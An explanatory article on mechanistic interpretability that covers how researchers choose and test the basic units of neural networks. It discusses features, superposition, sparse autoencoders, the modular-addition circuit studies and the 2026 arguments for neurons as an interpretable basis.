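# How researchers choose and test the basic units of neural networks

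## Why units must be chosen before they are understood

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Programmers design the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights, usually over very many examples, until the network performs its task well. Nobody needs to know what any one weight does for this to work. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a trained network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. Such an explanation describes parts and how they work together, so the researcher needs some idea of what the parts are. A unit is any part of a network that a researcher treats as elementary in an explanation.

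### What happens inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a design that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each input, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. For example, if each word is one token, a good model given the input "Michael Jordan plays" assigns a high probability to "basketball".

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. The numbers a network computes while processing an input are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each of the three positions in the sentence now has its own vector, and each layer adds to it in turn. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as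 a communication channel because it does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and adds its results back. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer has two blocks, one for attention and one called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole update in one line:

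new residual vector = old residual vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention block moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. At the position of "plays", each head computes a score for every position up to that point and turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. It then mixes information from those positions in those proportions and adds the result to the stream at "plays". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the link from "plays" to "Jordan" to illustrate what attention is for. A head that reads mostly from "Jordan" brings information about the player to the position where the model predicts the next word. Separate sets of weights determine where a head reads from and what it copies.

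The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix of weights to get a list of numbers that is typically four times as long. It passes each entry through an activation function and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. At "plays", an MLP block might combine information about Michael Jordan with information about sport and add a vector favouring basketball to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "plays" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities.

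### Why known weights are not an explanation

Anyone with the weights can repeat all of this arithmetic exactly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, and a full record of its calculations for "Michael Jordan plays" would contain every cause of the answer. But a reader could not learn from that record why the model favours "basketball" over "baseball", or what it would do with a different athlete. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the training goal, predicting the next token, also reveals little about how a model reaches it.

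Studying a network only through its inputs and outputs is impractical because there are too many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 inputs of ten tokens. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the situation to reverse engineering a compiled program, where an engineer has the machine instructions but not the readable source code. The engineer can study the instructions instead of trying every input, because they are a finite description of everything the program does. But the engineer must work out which stretches of memory hold which variables. The line "y = x + 5" is useless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Olah likens a network's weights to the instructions and its activations to the memory. A weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so its meaning depends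 on what both activations mean. Olah concludes that researchers must split the activations into pieces that they can understand separately.

A network's activations do not come already split into meaningful units. Suppose someone applies the same rotation to every vector in the residual stream and adjusts all the matrices that read from it and write to it. Elhage and colleagues observe that the model's behaviour does not change. Yet the 500th entry now holds a different number on almost every input, so there is no reason to expect that entry to mean anything on its own. Neurons are more likely to be meaningful individually, because the activation function acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result. Researchers call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. It encourages meaningful properties to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

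An explanation of the basketball prediction might be that one part registers that the text is about Michael Jordan, another carries this to the last position, and a third raises the score of "basketball". This names each part by its role and leaves open how the part works. Explanations in biology have the same form. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) draws on philosophers who define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. One neuroscientist may treat the firing of a brain cell as a simple step in an explanation, and another can then explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. The first explanation could be given without the second, but the second needed something like the first, since someone had to pick out the cell before asking what went on inside it.

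Choosing a unit this early is risky. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that an analysis with the wrong basic units will fail however well it is done. If a network stores information in combinations of neurons, studying neurons one at a time will miss it. They add that even methods thought to make few assumptions assume something about which components to study.

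In the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, researchers could still read out the details of a task from the activity of many cells after excluding the cells that were individually selective for those details. A search for selective cells would have missed this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a reason to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. It also cites an artificial network in which single neurons had clear meanings and changing those neurons changed the network's behaviour. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that either the single neuron or the large population is the right unit.

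### "Zoom In" and the comparison with cells

Researchers have disagreed about the right unit for a long time. The history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed how a network can spread one concept over many neurons. Later researchers often studied individual neurons. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found in 2014 that an image classifier's early layers detected edges and its deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Others found neurons in language networks that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line.

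*Zoom In*, an essay published in March 2020, turned these findings into a research programme. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then all at the AI company OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

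Their glossary defines a feature as any function that assigns a single number to an input. In practice, they identified features with directions in activation space, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, and very often with single neurons. Researchers still dispute the definition. Their best-studied examples are curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. When the team rotated an image that strongly activated one of these neurons, its activity faded and the neuron for the next angle became active. The team also used their understanding of how the network detects curves to write a set of weights by hand, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. This result is much stronger evidence than a collection of images that activate a neuron, because it tests an explanation of how the neuron works.

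A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights between them. One neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its incoming weights show that window detectors excite it when active in the upper part of its field of view, and wheel detectors when active in the lower part. The researchers could interpret these weights once they knew what the neurons at both ends stood for.

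The third claim had the least support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several vision networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1. They had not checked whether complex features or whole circuits also recurred across networks.

"Zoom In" presented its three claims as speculation and compared them to an early version of cell theory. In 1839 the physiologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive: the cell is the basic unit of living things, and it is both a distinct entity and a building block. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong. The comparison is a fair warning about bold claims, but it makes features seem a little better defined than they are. A microscope can show a cell's boundary, whereas a direction in activation space has no visible edge and infinitely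 many other directions around it.

### The cat and car neuron

Single neurons were a convenient choice of unit in InceptionV1 because so many of them had one clear meaning, though others did not. The neuron labelled 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these might share some subtle property. But the images they generated to activate the neuron strongly contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common that would explain the response. The researchers called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

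Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections that a researcher cannot consider separately.

Polysemanticity is an observation about how neurons respond. Superposition is one hypothesis about why they respond that way, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. People often confuse the two, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer might have two neurons and only two features, cats and cars. A cat raises the activation of both neurons, while a car raises the first and lowers the second. The first neuron responds to both cats and cars, even though two dimensions are enough for two features. The sum of the two activations recovers the cat feature and the difference recovers the car feature,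 so rotating the axes gives each feature its own axis. A puzzling neuron may also have only one meaning. Some neurons that first confused the InceptionV1 team turned out to detect places with fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other.

InceptionV1 contains a hint of superposition. The layer after the car detector has no dedicated car neuron, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so difficulty telling them apart cannot explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues suggested that sharing saves neurons, and that a later layer can still recover which one was present as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

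### Three features in two dimensions

For example, three features, A, B and C, can share a plane, which has only two dimensions. Each feature has an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between any two arrows, so A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To store an input, the network multiplies each active feature's arrow by that feature's strength and adds up the resulting arrows. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored point with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products.

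If only A is active, the stored point is (1, 0). Feature A reads 1. B and C each read −0.5, although neither is present, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. These false readings are interference. They are all negative, so a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes them completely. The method breaks down when features are active together:

| Active features | Readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
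|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two equally strong features are recovered at half strength, a weak feature next to a strong one disappears, and three at once cancel out. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs, but this rises to half of all inputs if each is active half the time.

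Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of invented features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU at the end. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so their interference is positive, about 0.31. A ReLU alone does not remove positive interference, so the network learned to subtract a small amount before the ReLU. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement in a plane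 is the triangle above.

A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Those extra directions could be useful in a language model. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP blocks contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of them write to that stream. This does not prove that large models rely on superposition. The toy networks had features that the researchers had invented and listed in advance, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

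If superposition occurs in a real network, the network represents more features than it has neurons, so no rotation of the neuron axes can give each feature its own axis. Two axes, for example, can't provide separate axes for three features. Researchers therefore need a list of more directions than the network has neurons. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn such lists.

The work on a network therefore has a natural order. Suppose a researcher wants to explain how InceptionV1 recognises cars. The researcher first states a claim, for instance that one part of a certain layer represents cars and that later layers use it, and then chooses a kind of unit, such as a neuron, a direction across several neurons, or a piece of the weights. The researcher can list the neurons directly but needs a method to extract directions. The next step is to join the units into a circuit, from windows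 and wheels to the final label, and test it by changing its parts. If the car direction works as claimed, removing it should make the network worse at recognising cars but leave its recognition of dogs mostly intact, even though the same neurons contribute to both.

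## What it means to call a unit real

If the test of InceptionV1's car direction succeeds, it shows that the direction matters. It may still be wrong to call the direction "car", or to think that the network is made of such directions. These three claims differ in strength, but researchers use the word "feature" for all of them and have no agreed standard for judging them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

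### Four definitions of a feature

Interpretability researchers tend to define features as the primitives of the network's own algorithm, like the variables in the source code of a compiled program. To show that a feature is real in this sense, a researcher would have to show that later layers compute with it and that no other set of variables describes the computation equally well. This is hard because a network may not follow any single clean algorithm, and if it does, people may be unable to find or understand it.

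In practice, researchers often use "feature" more loosely, to mean a property of the input that the network represents in a form they can manipulate to change its behaviour in a sensible way. Barez and colleagues similarly define a feature as "a manipulable manifestation of a concept of interest". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three conditions for representing a property, taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if a researcher copies the relevant activity from a picture of a car into the network while it processes a picture of a lawn, the network should become more likely to report a car.

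Chris Olah's team at the AI company Anthropic has defined a feature as something that would have its own neuron in a large enough network. This definition allows for superposition. The car feature in InceptionV1 can count as a feature even where it shares neurons with dog features, because a larger network might have room to separate them. The natural test would be to train larger networks and look for the neuron. But a claim about one network then depends on another that may not exist, and nobody knows how large is large enough. The team presented the definition as an imperfect best attempt.

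The easiest definition to apply counts each entry in a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary as a feature. Under this definition, training the autoencoder is the only evidence needed, but it shows little. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training produces one sparse set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, and that other sets might do so too. They call any subspace of a layer's representation a feature and leave it to experiments to show whether it means anything. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) goes further, defining features as directions in activation space and calling them the fundamental unit of a network's representations. The definition alone cannot justify calling them fundamental, since it does not specify which directions matter.

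Some of the confusion arises because "feature" sometimes refers to a part of the network and sometimes to a property of the input, as Williams and colleagues observe. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle of a representation and the thing it represents its content. The car direction, for example, is a vehicle whose content is cars. A researcher can be right that a network represents cars but wrong about which part of the network represents them.

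### One network, three descriptions

The definitions can disagree even about a simple network. Suppose a model sorts pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and researchers study one of its layers using twenty pictures. Two numbers account for most of that layer's activity. One is 1 for blue objects and −1 for red ones, and the other is 1 for cubes and −1 for eggs. The next layer uses both to choose a word.

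| Picture | Two properties: colour, shape | Four types: blue egg, blue cube, red egg, red cube |
|---|---|---|
| Blue egg | 1, −1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blue cube | 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Red egg | −1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Red cube | −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Three descriptions of this layer fit the twenty pictures. A software engineer would probably say that it has two variables. It is equally accurate to say that it has four units, one for each type of object. The third description has twenty units, one per picture, and only records what the network does with each.

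The descriptions differ in what they predict about anything else. Going from a blue egg to a red egg changes the layer's activations by (−2, 0), and so does going from a blue cube to a red cube. The two-property description implies that these changes must match. If there are four separate types, the match is a coincidence. A researcher could add (−2, 0) to the activations for a blue cube and check whether the model answers "red cube". A researcher could also test a purple egg, for which the two-property description suggests a colour value near zero, while the list of twenty pictures gives no basis for a prediction.

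In practice, the network might also have learned that furry objects are usually blue eggs and that slightly translucent ones are usually blue cubes. These clues add small differences that colour and shape don't capture, so the activations for the four types may no longer lie in one plane. Describing the layer by type could then reconstruct the activations more accurately than describing it by colour and shape. A sparse autoencoder may also be more likely to learn the types because they require only one active unit per picture.

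These descriptions lie on a spectrum from memorisation, through case analysis, to true primitives. Memorisation treats each input separately, which is the right level of detail for facts a network has memorised, such as celebrities' birthdays. Case analysis groups inputs that the network handles alike, much as software testers divide possible inputs into classes and test each class instead of every input. If the network treats all red cubes alike, checking a few of them reveals a lot about the rest, whether or not "red cube" is a variable in its algorithm. But the groups may stop matching the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. True primitives are what the network computes with, so they should match its behaviour on those inputs too.

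The strongest claims to have found true primitives come from small networks trained on mathematical tasks. Even in these networks, researchers have had to revise their account of what a unit does.

### The multiplier in a modular addition network

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 plus 20 is 7, the remainder after dividing 120 by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this and set out to discover its algorithm.

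They found that the network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so counting from 0 to 112 goes around the circle about k times. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and sums above 112 wrap around automatically. This network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To score a possible answer c, it adds up the cosine of the angle for a + b − c at each frequency. For 100 plus 20, the correct answer 7 gives a whole number of turns at every frequency, so each cosine is 1 and the score is 5 if all frequencies count equally. The wrong answer 8 scores about −2, because its five cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97.

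The network still has to get from the angles of a and b to the angle of their sum. The textbook formula uses products:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the attention and MLP layers together carry out this calculation. Ten directions in the MLP's activations matched the required sines and cosines of a + b, with over 90% of the variance explained in each case. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. They established what the MLP computes by checking every pair of inputs, of which there are only 12,769. But they did not explain how the MLP could multiply when a ReLU layer has no operation for multiplying two inputs together.

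One of the researchers behind this account later suggested how an MLP could multiply two numbers. The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For 3 and 2, that is 25/4 − 1/4, or 6. Several ReLU neurons together can approximate a curve with straight segments, so an MLP could approximate the two squares and subtract one from the other. This was a reasonable guess about the method, but it assumed that the MLP was multiplying in the first place.

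Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found something else. They studied a variant, which earlier researchers had named the "pizza" network, with a modulus of 59 and attention fixed at equal weights. Attention in this network simply averages the points for a and b. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies at half the sum of their angles, so the MLP needs to double an angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one preferred angle and favours the answers at twice that angle. The preferred angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles, and the area is known exactly:

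∫ ReLU[cos(s/2 + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − t)

Here s is the angle for a + b, and t is the angle for a possible answer. The variable φ sets a neuron's preferred angle and runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when t equals s, the angle for the correct answer. No part of the MLP multiplies sines by cosines.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3–5%. They also used the weights alone, without running every input, to prove upper bounds on this error. The bounds were loose, at 48–70%, but a proof of this kind requires some understanding of how the neurons work together. They then trained more networks from different seeds, bringing the total to 151. In 100 of these, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. The errors were below 10% for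 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

The new account also needed a correction. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and has no angle to double, so the network's scores should become weak, but they mostly do not. Yip and colleagues traced this to a smaller signal in each neuron at twice its main frequency, which helps in exactly these cases.

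A network with fixed attention might differ from the original, which could learn where to attend. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs, including trained models from the study that had distinguished them. In both designs, the inputs to the MLP formed a filled disc, as expected if attention averages. They should have formed a circle if attention had already added the angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found that the input to a first-layer neuron is well described by a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, whereas Nanda and colleagues had described most neurons using products of such waves. Neither comparison included the original network, which used a modulus of 113, but together they make it likely that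 the same revision applies there. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that multiplication is unnecessary. It shows that in a two-layer network of ReLU neurons with random phases, where each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, the probability of the correct answer tends to one as the number of neurons grows.

Much of the 2023 account still holds. The network represents numbers as points on circles, a few frequencies account for most of its computation, and the formula for scoring answers fits. The evidence no longer supports the multiplier or the guess about squares. The "clock" and "pizza" networks, once an example of two algorithms for one task, now appear to use the same one. The choice of unit has also changed. A single neuron supplies one rectangle, which gives little information about the sum by itself, so the useful unit is the whole group of neurons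 that share a frequency. In 2025, Beckmann and Queloz still described the MLP's weights as encoding the angle-addition formulas, although the evidence no longer supports that label.

### Are there true units to find?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think neural networks contain real features. They argue that a network that succeeds on new inputs must have learned some of the structure in its training data. The steps by which it uses that structure already form an explanation of its output, which researchers can extract. They call the ideal version of this explanation the ur-explanation. Features are its variables, and researchers must discover them as physicists discovered subatomic particles. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the network's activations at every layer, which is a stricter standard than matching only the final output.

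Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They apply it first to the network, whose success on new data would be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply it to the researcher's explanation, which probably resembles the ur-explanation if it predicts the activations at each layer and remains accurate when researchers intervene. They conclude that people should be realists about features, and that each network has only one ur-explanation.

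The argument supports the claim that structure exists better than the claim that only one description of it is correct. All three descriptions of the coloured shapes are faithful on the twenty pictures, because they all match the layer's activations there. One could choose the shortest, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do link explanation to compression. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that simplicity and similar virtues do not always pick out one explanation. It argues that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, a condition called identifiability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the 2023 account of modular addition as an example of a faithful explanation. That account predicted the network's scores very well but was probably wrong about the MLP.

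Realists can also look for agreement between networks. Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it exists whether or not anyone classifies things that way, and chemical elements are a standard example. If features are natural kinds, different networks should arrive at the same ones. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) predicts this for networks with different architectures. McCracken and colleagues found a small example, one general algorithm in both transformers and plain MLPs. Agreement is weaker evidence when the networks share a training method, because the agreement may come from quirks of that method.

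Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". Researchers often borrow Plato's phrase and speak of carving networks at their joints, which presumes that the joints exist regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one of them as the only correct level. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose. When sparse autoencoders of different sizes produce coarser or finer lists of features, a realist sees a problem to solve, while a pluralist may see several usable levels of detail.

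A more pragmatic group sets the question aside. Joshi and colleagues describe a recent shift towards judging methods by measurable results instead of by whether they explain a model's internals. For example, a company that wants to detect harmful requests can use any direction that detects them. Joshi and colleagues object that success on one test does not show when a method will stop working. They take identifiability to concern what evidence can recover rather than what exists, so their own position is not realist either. They compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two descriptions of a network may seem equivalent until someone finds an experiment that distinguishes them.

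The two sides disagree less than it seems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network can be described at several levels, and that the best explanation depends partly on the reader's concepts and goals. For example, a safety guarantee requires more precision than rough steering. The two sides still dispute whether two different divisions at the same level can both be right. For the coloured shapes, a realist would ask what the next layer uses. If part of that layer responds to colour regardless of shape, then colour is a better candidate for a variable than "red cube". A pluralist can accept this and still prefer the four types for checking the model's answers. They disagree only if someone treats the usefulness of the four types as proof that the network computes with them.

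### Claims a researcher can choose among

Researchers can avoid much of this argument by stating exactly what they claim. The list below runs from the weakest claim to the strongest, using the example of a unit that someone has labelled "red". It draws on distinctions made by Joshi and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues.

1. Useful label: the word "red" helps people predict when the unit is active, including on pictures that nobody used to choose the label. Even this can fail. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports numerous features whose automatic labels did not match their behaviour.

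2. Information present: a simple classifier can tell from the unit whether an object is red. The network may ignore that information. Hu and colleagues cite research on human vision in which scientists could read an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it.

3. Used by the network: changing the unit changes the model's answers under the conditions tested. In a chatbot, an edit that makes the model refuse a request shows that the edited part can affect refusal. It does not show that this part is the refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

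4. Known role: the researcher can say what the unit does and correctly predict what will change and what will not. Switching red to blue should turn "red cube" into "blue cube" but never into "red egg". A large effect is not enough. Zebra finches stop singing normally when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, but they recover after permanent damage to it, because sudden silencing also disrupts other regions.

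5. Stable part of a mechanism: the researcher knows how the unit works with others, and the same arrangement returns across inputs, methods and training runs. Sometimes the roles return but different components fill them, in which case the claim should be about the roles.

6. The network's own part: the evidence rules out rival divisions at the same level, and the researcher can explain how the unit does its job. This is a demanding standard, since several different circuits can explain even a small network equally well. The multiplier in the modular addition network had a well-tested role in 2023, but it would not have met this standard.

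## Starting from neurons and other built-in parts

The easiest units to find are those built into the architecture, such as neurons and attention heads, because anyone with the weights already has the full list. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that researchers can use neurons without training a sparse autoencoder to learn a dictionary or collecting labelled examples for a concept classifier.

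Neurons also account for the output of an MLP block exactly, while a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations it rebuilds. Each neuron has one vector of weights that it reads with and another that it writes. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the vector it writes, then:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

A neuron with an activation of 3 and a writing vector of (2, −1) adds (6, −3) to the residual stream. A later neuron that reads with the vector (0.5, 0) receives 3 from it, before the model rescales the stream. Researchers can calculate such influences for every pair of neurons. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) scored each earlier part of the network by how well its writing vector matches a neuron's reading vector and how much its activation varies. Most matches were close to zero. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models,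 a small subset of the earlier parts closely reproduced a neuron's activation even with all the others held at their average values.

### Why neuron coordinates are special

Any rotated set of axes would add up to the same output, so an exact sum doesn't single out neurons. The argument for neurons rests on their privileged basis, which comes from the activation function. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the network would compute something different.

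The same argument fails for the block's output, because no function acts on the entries one at a time once the second matrix has combined the neurons. If the output is (1, 0) and a later neuron's input weights are (1, 0), their dot product is 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into about (0.71, 0.71), and their dot product is still 1. Neurons inside an MLP are therefore natural candidates for units, but the entries of its output are not, unless something else in the model makes those coordinates special.

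Each attention head makes its own addition to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove one head cleanly. Inside a head, though, the copied information passes only through matrices, so its individual coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the stream.

Many current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream. This multiplication also happens neuron by neuron, so the basis is still privileged. But a gated neuron's output can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and the neuron may do different jobs in each case. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often study them separately.

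### The case against single neurons

In the ideal case that Elhage and colleagues describe, each neuron in an image classifier would respond to one visual feature, such as a left-facing curve. But one neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and car fronts, and early results from language models were further from the ideal. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

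Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, so no single neuron would explain how a model recalls them.

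### The 2026 defence of neurons

Cammarata, one of the researchers behind "Zoom In", now rejects its best-known evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the AI company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The original team thought that later neurons could recover the car feature from a combination of dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination. Without a later neuron to recover the feature, the mixture stores nothing the network can use.

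Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. The original team had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer, but Cammarata judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in the new version. Because the number of neurons hadn't changed, this suggests that a shortage of neurons hadn't made the original layer hard to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, and larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car.

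Cammarata attributes most of the polysemanticity that remains to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role expands to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron can respond to unrelated patterns.

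It is hard to decide what counts as related, because people can find a link between almost any two things once they look for one. A neuron's history during training is therefore better evidence than a link found afterwards. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

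The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes Cammarata's new view that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. The report also includes criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

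In November, a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to the circuits the neuron took part in. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were truly polysemantic.

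They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether it was good enough to predict the neuron's behaviour. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description as loose as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from most other writing. A harder test was to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

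Even a small share of a model's neurons can be a lot to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left the expert that processes every token out of their count. With it included, the model they studied keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule.

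The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. Much of the sorting in those models therefore happens before the neurons act. Inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

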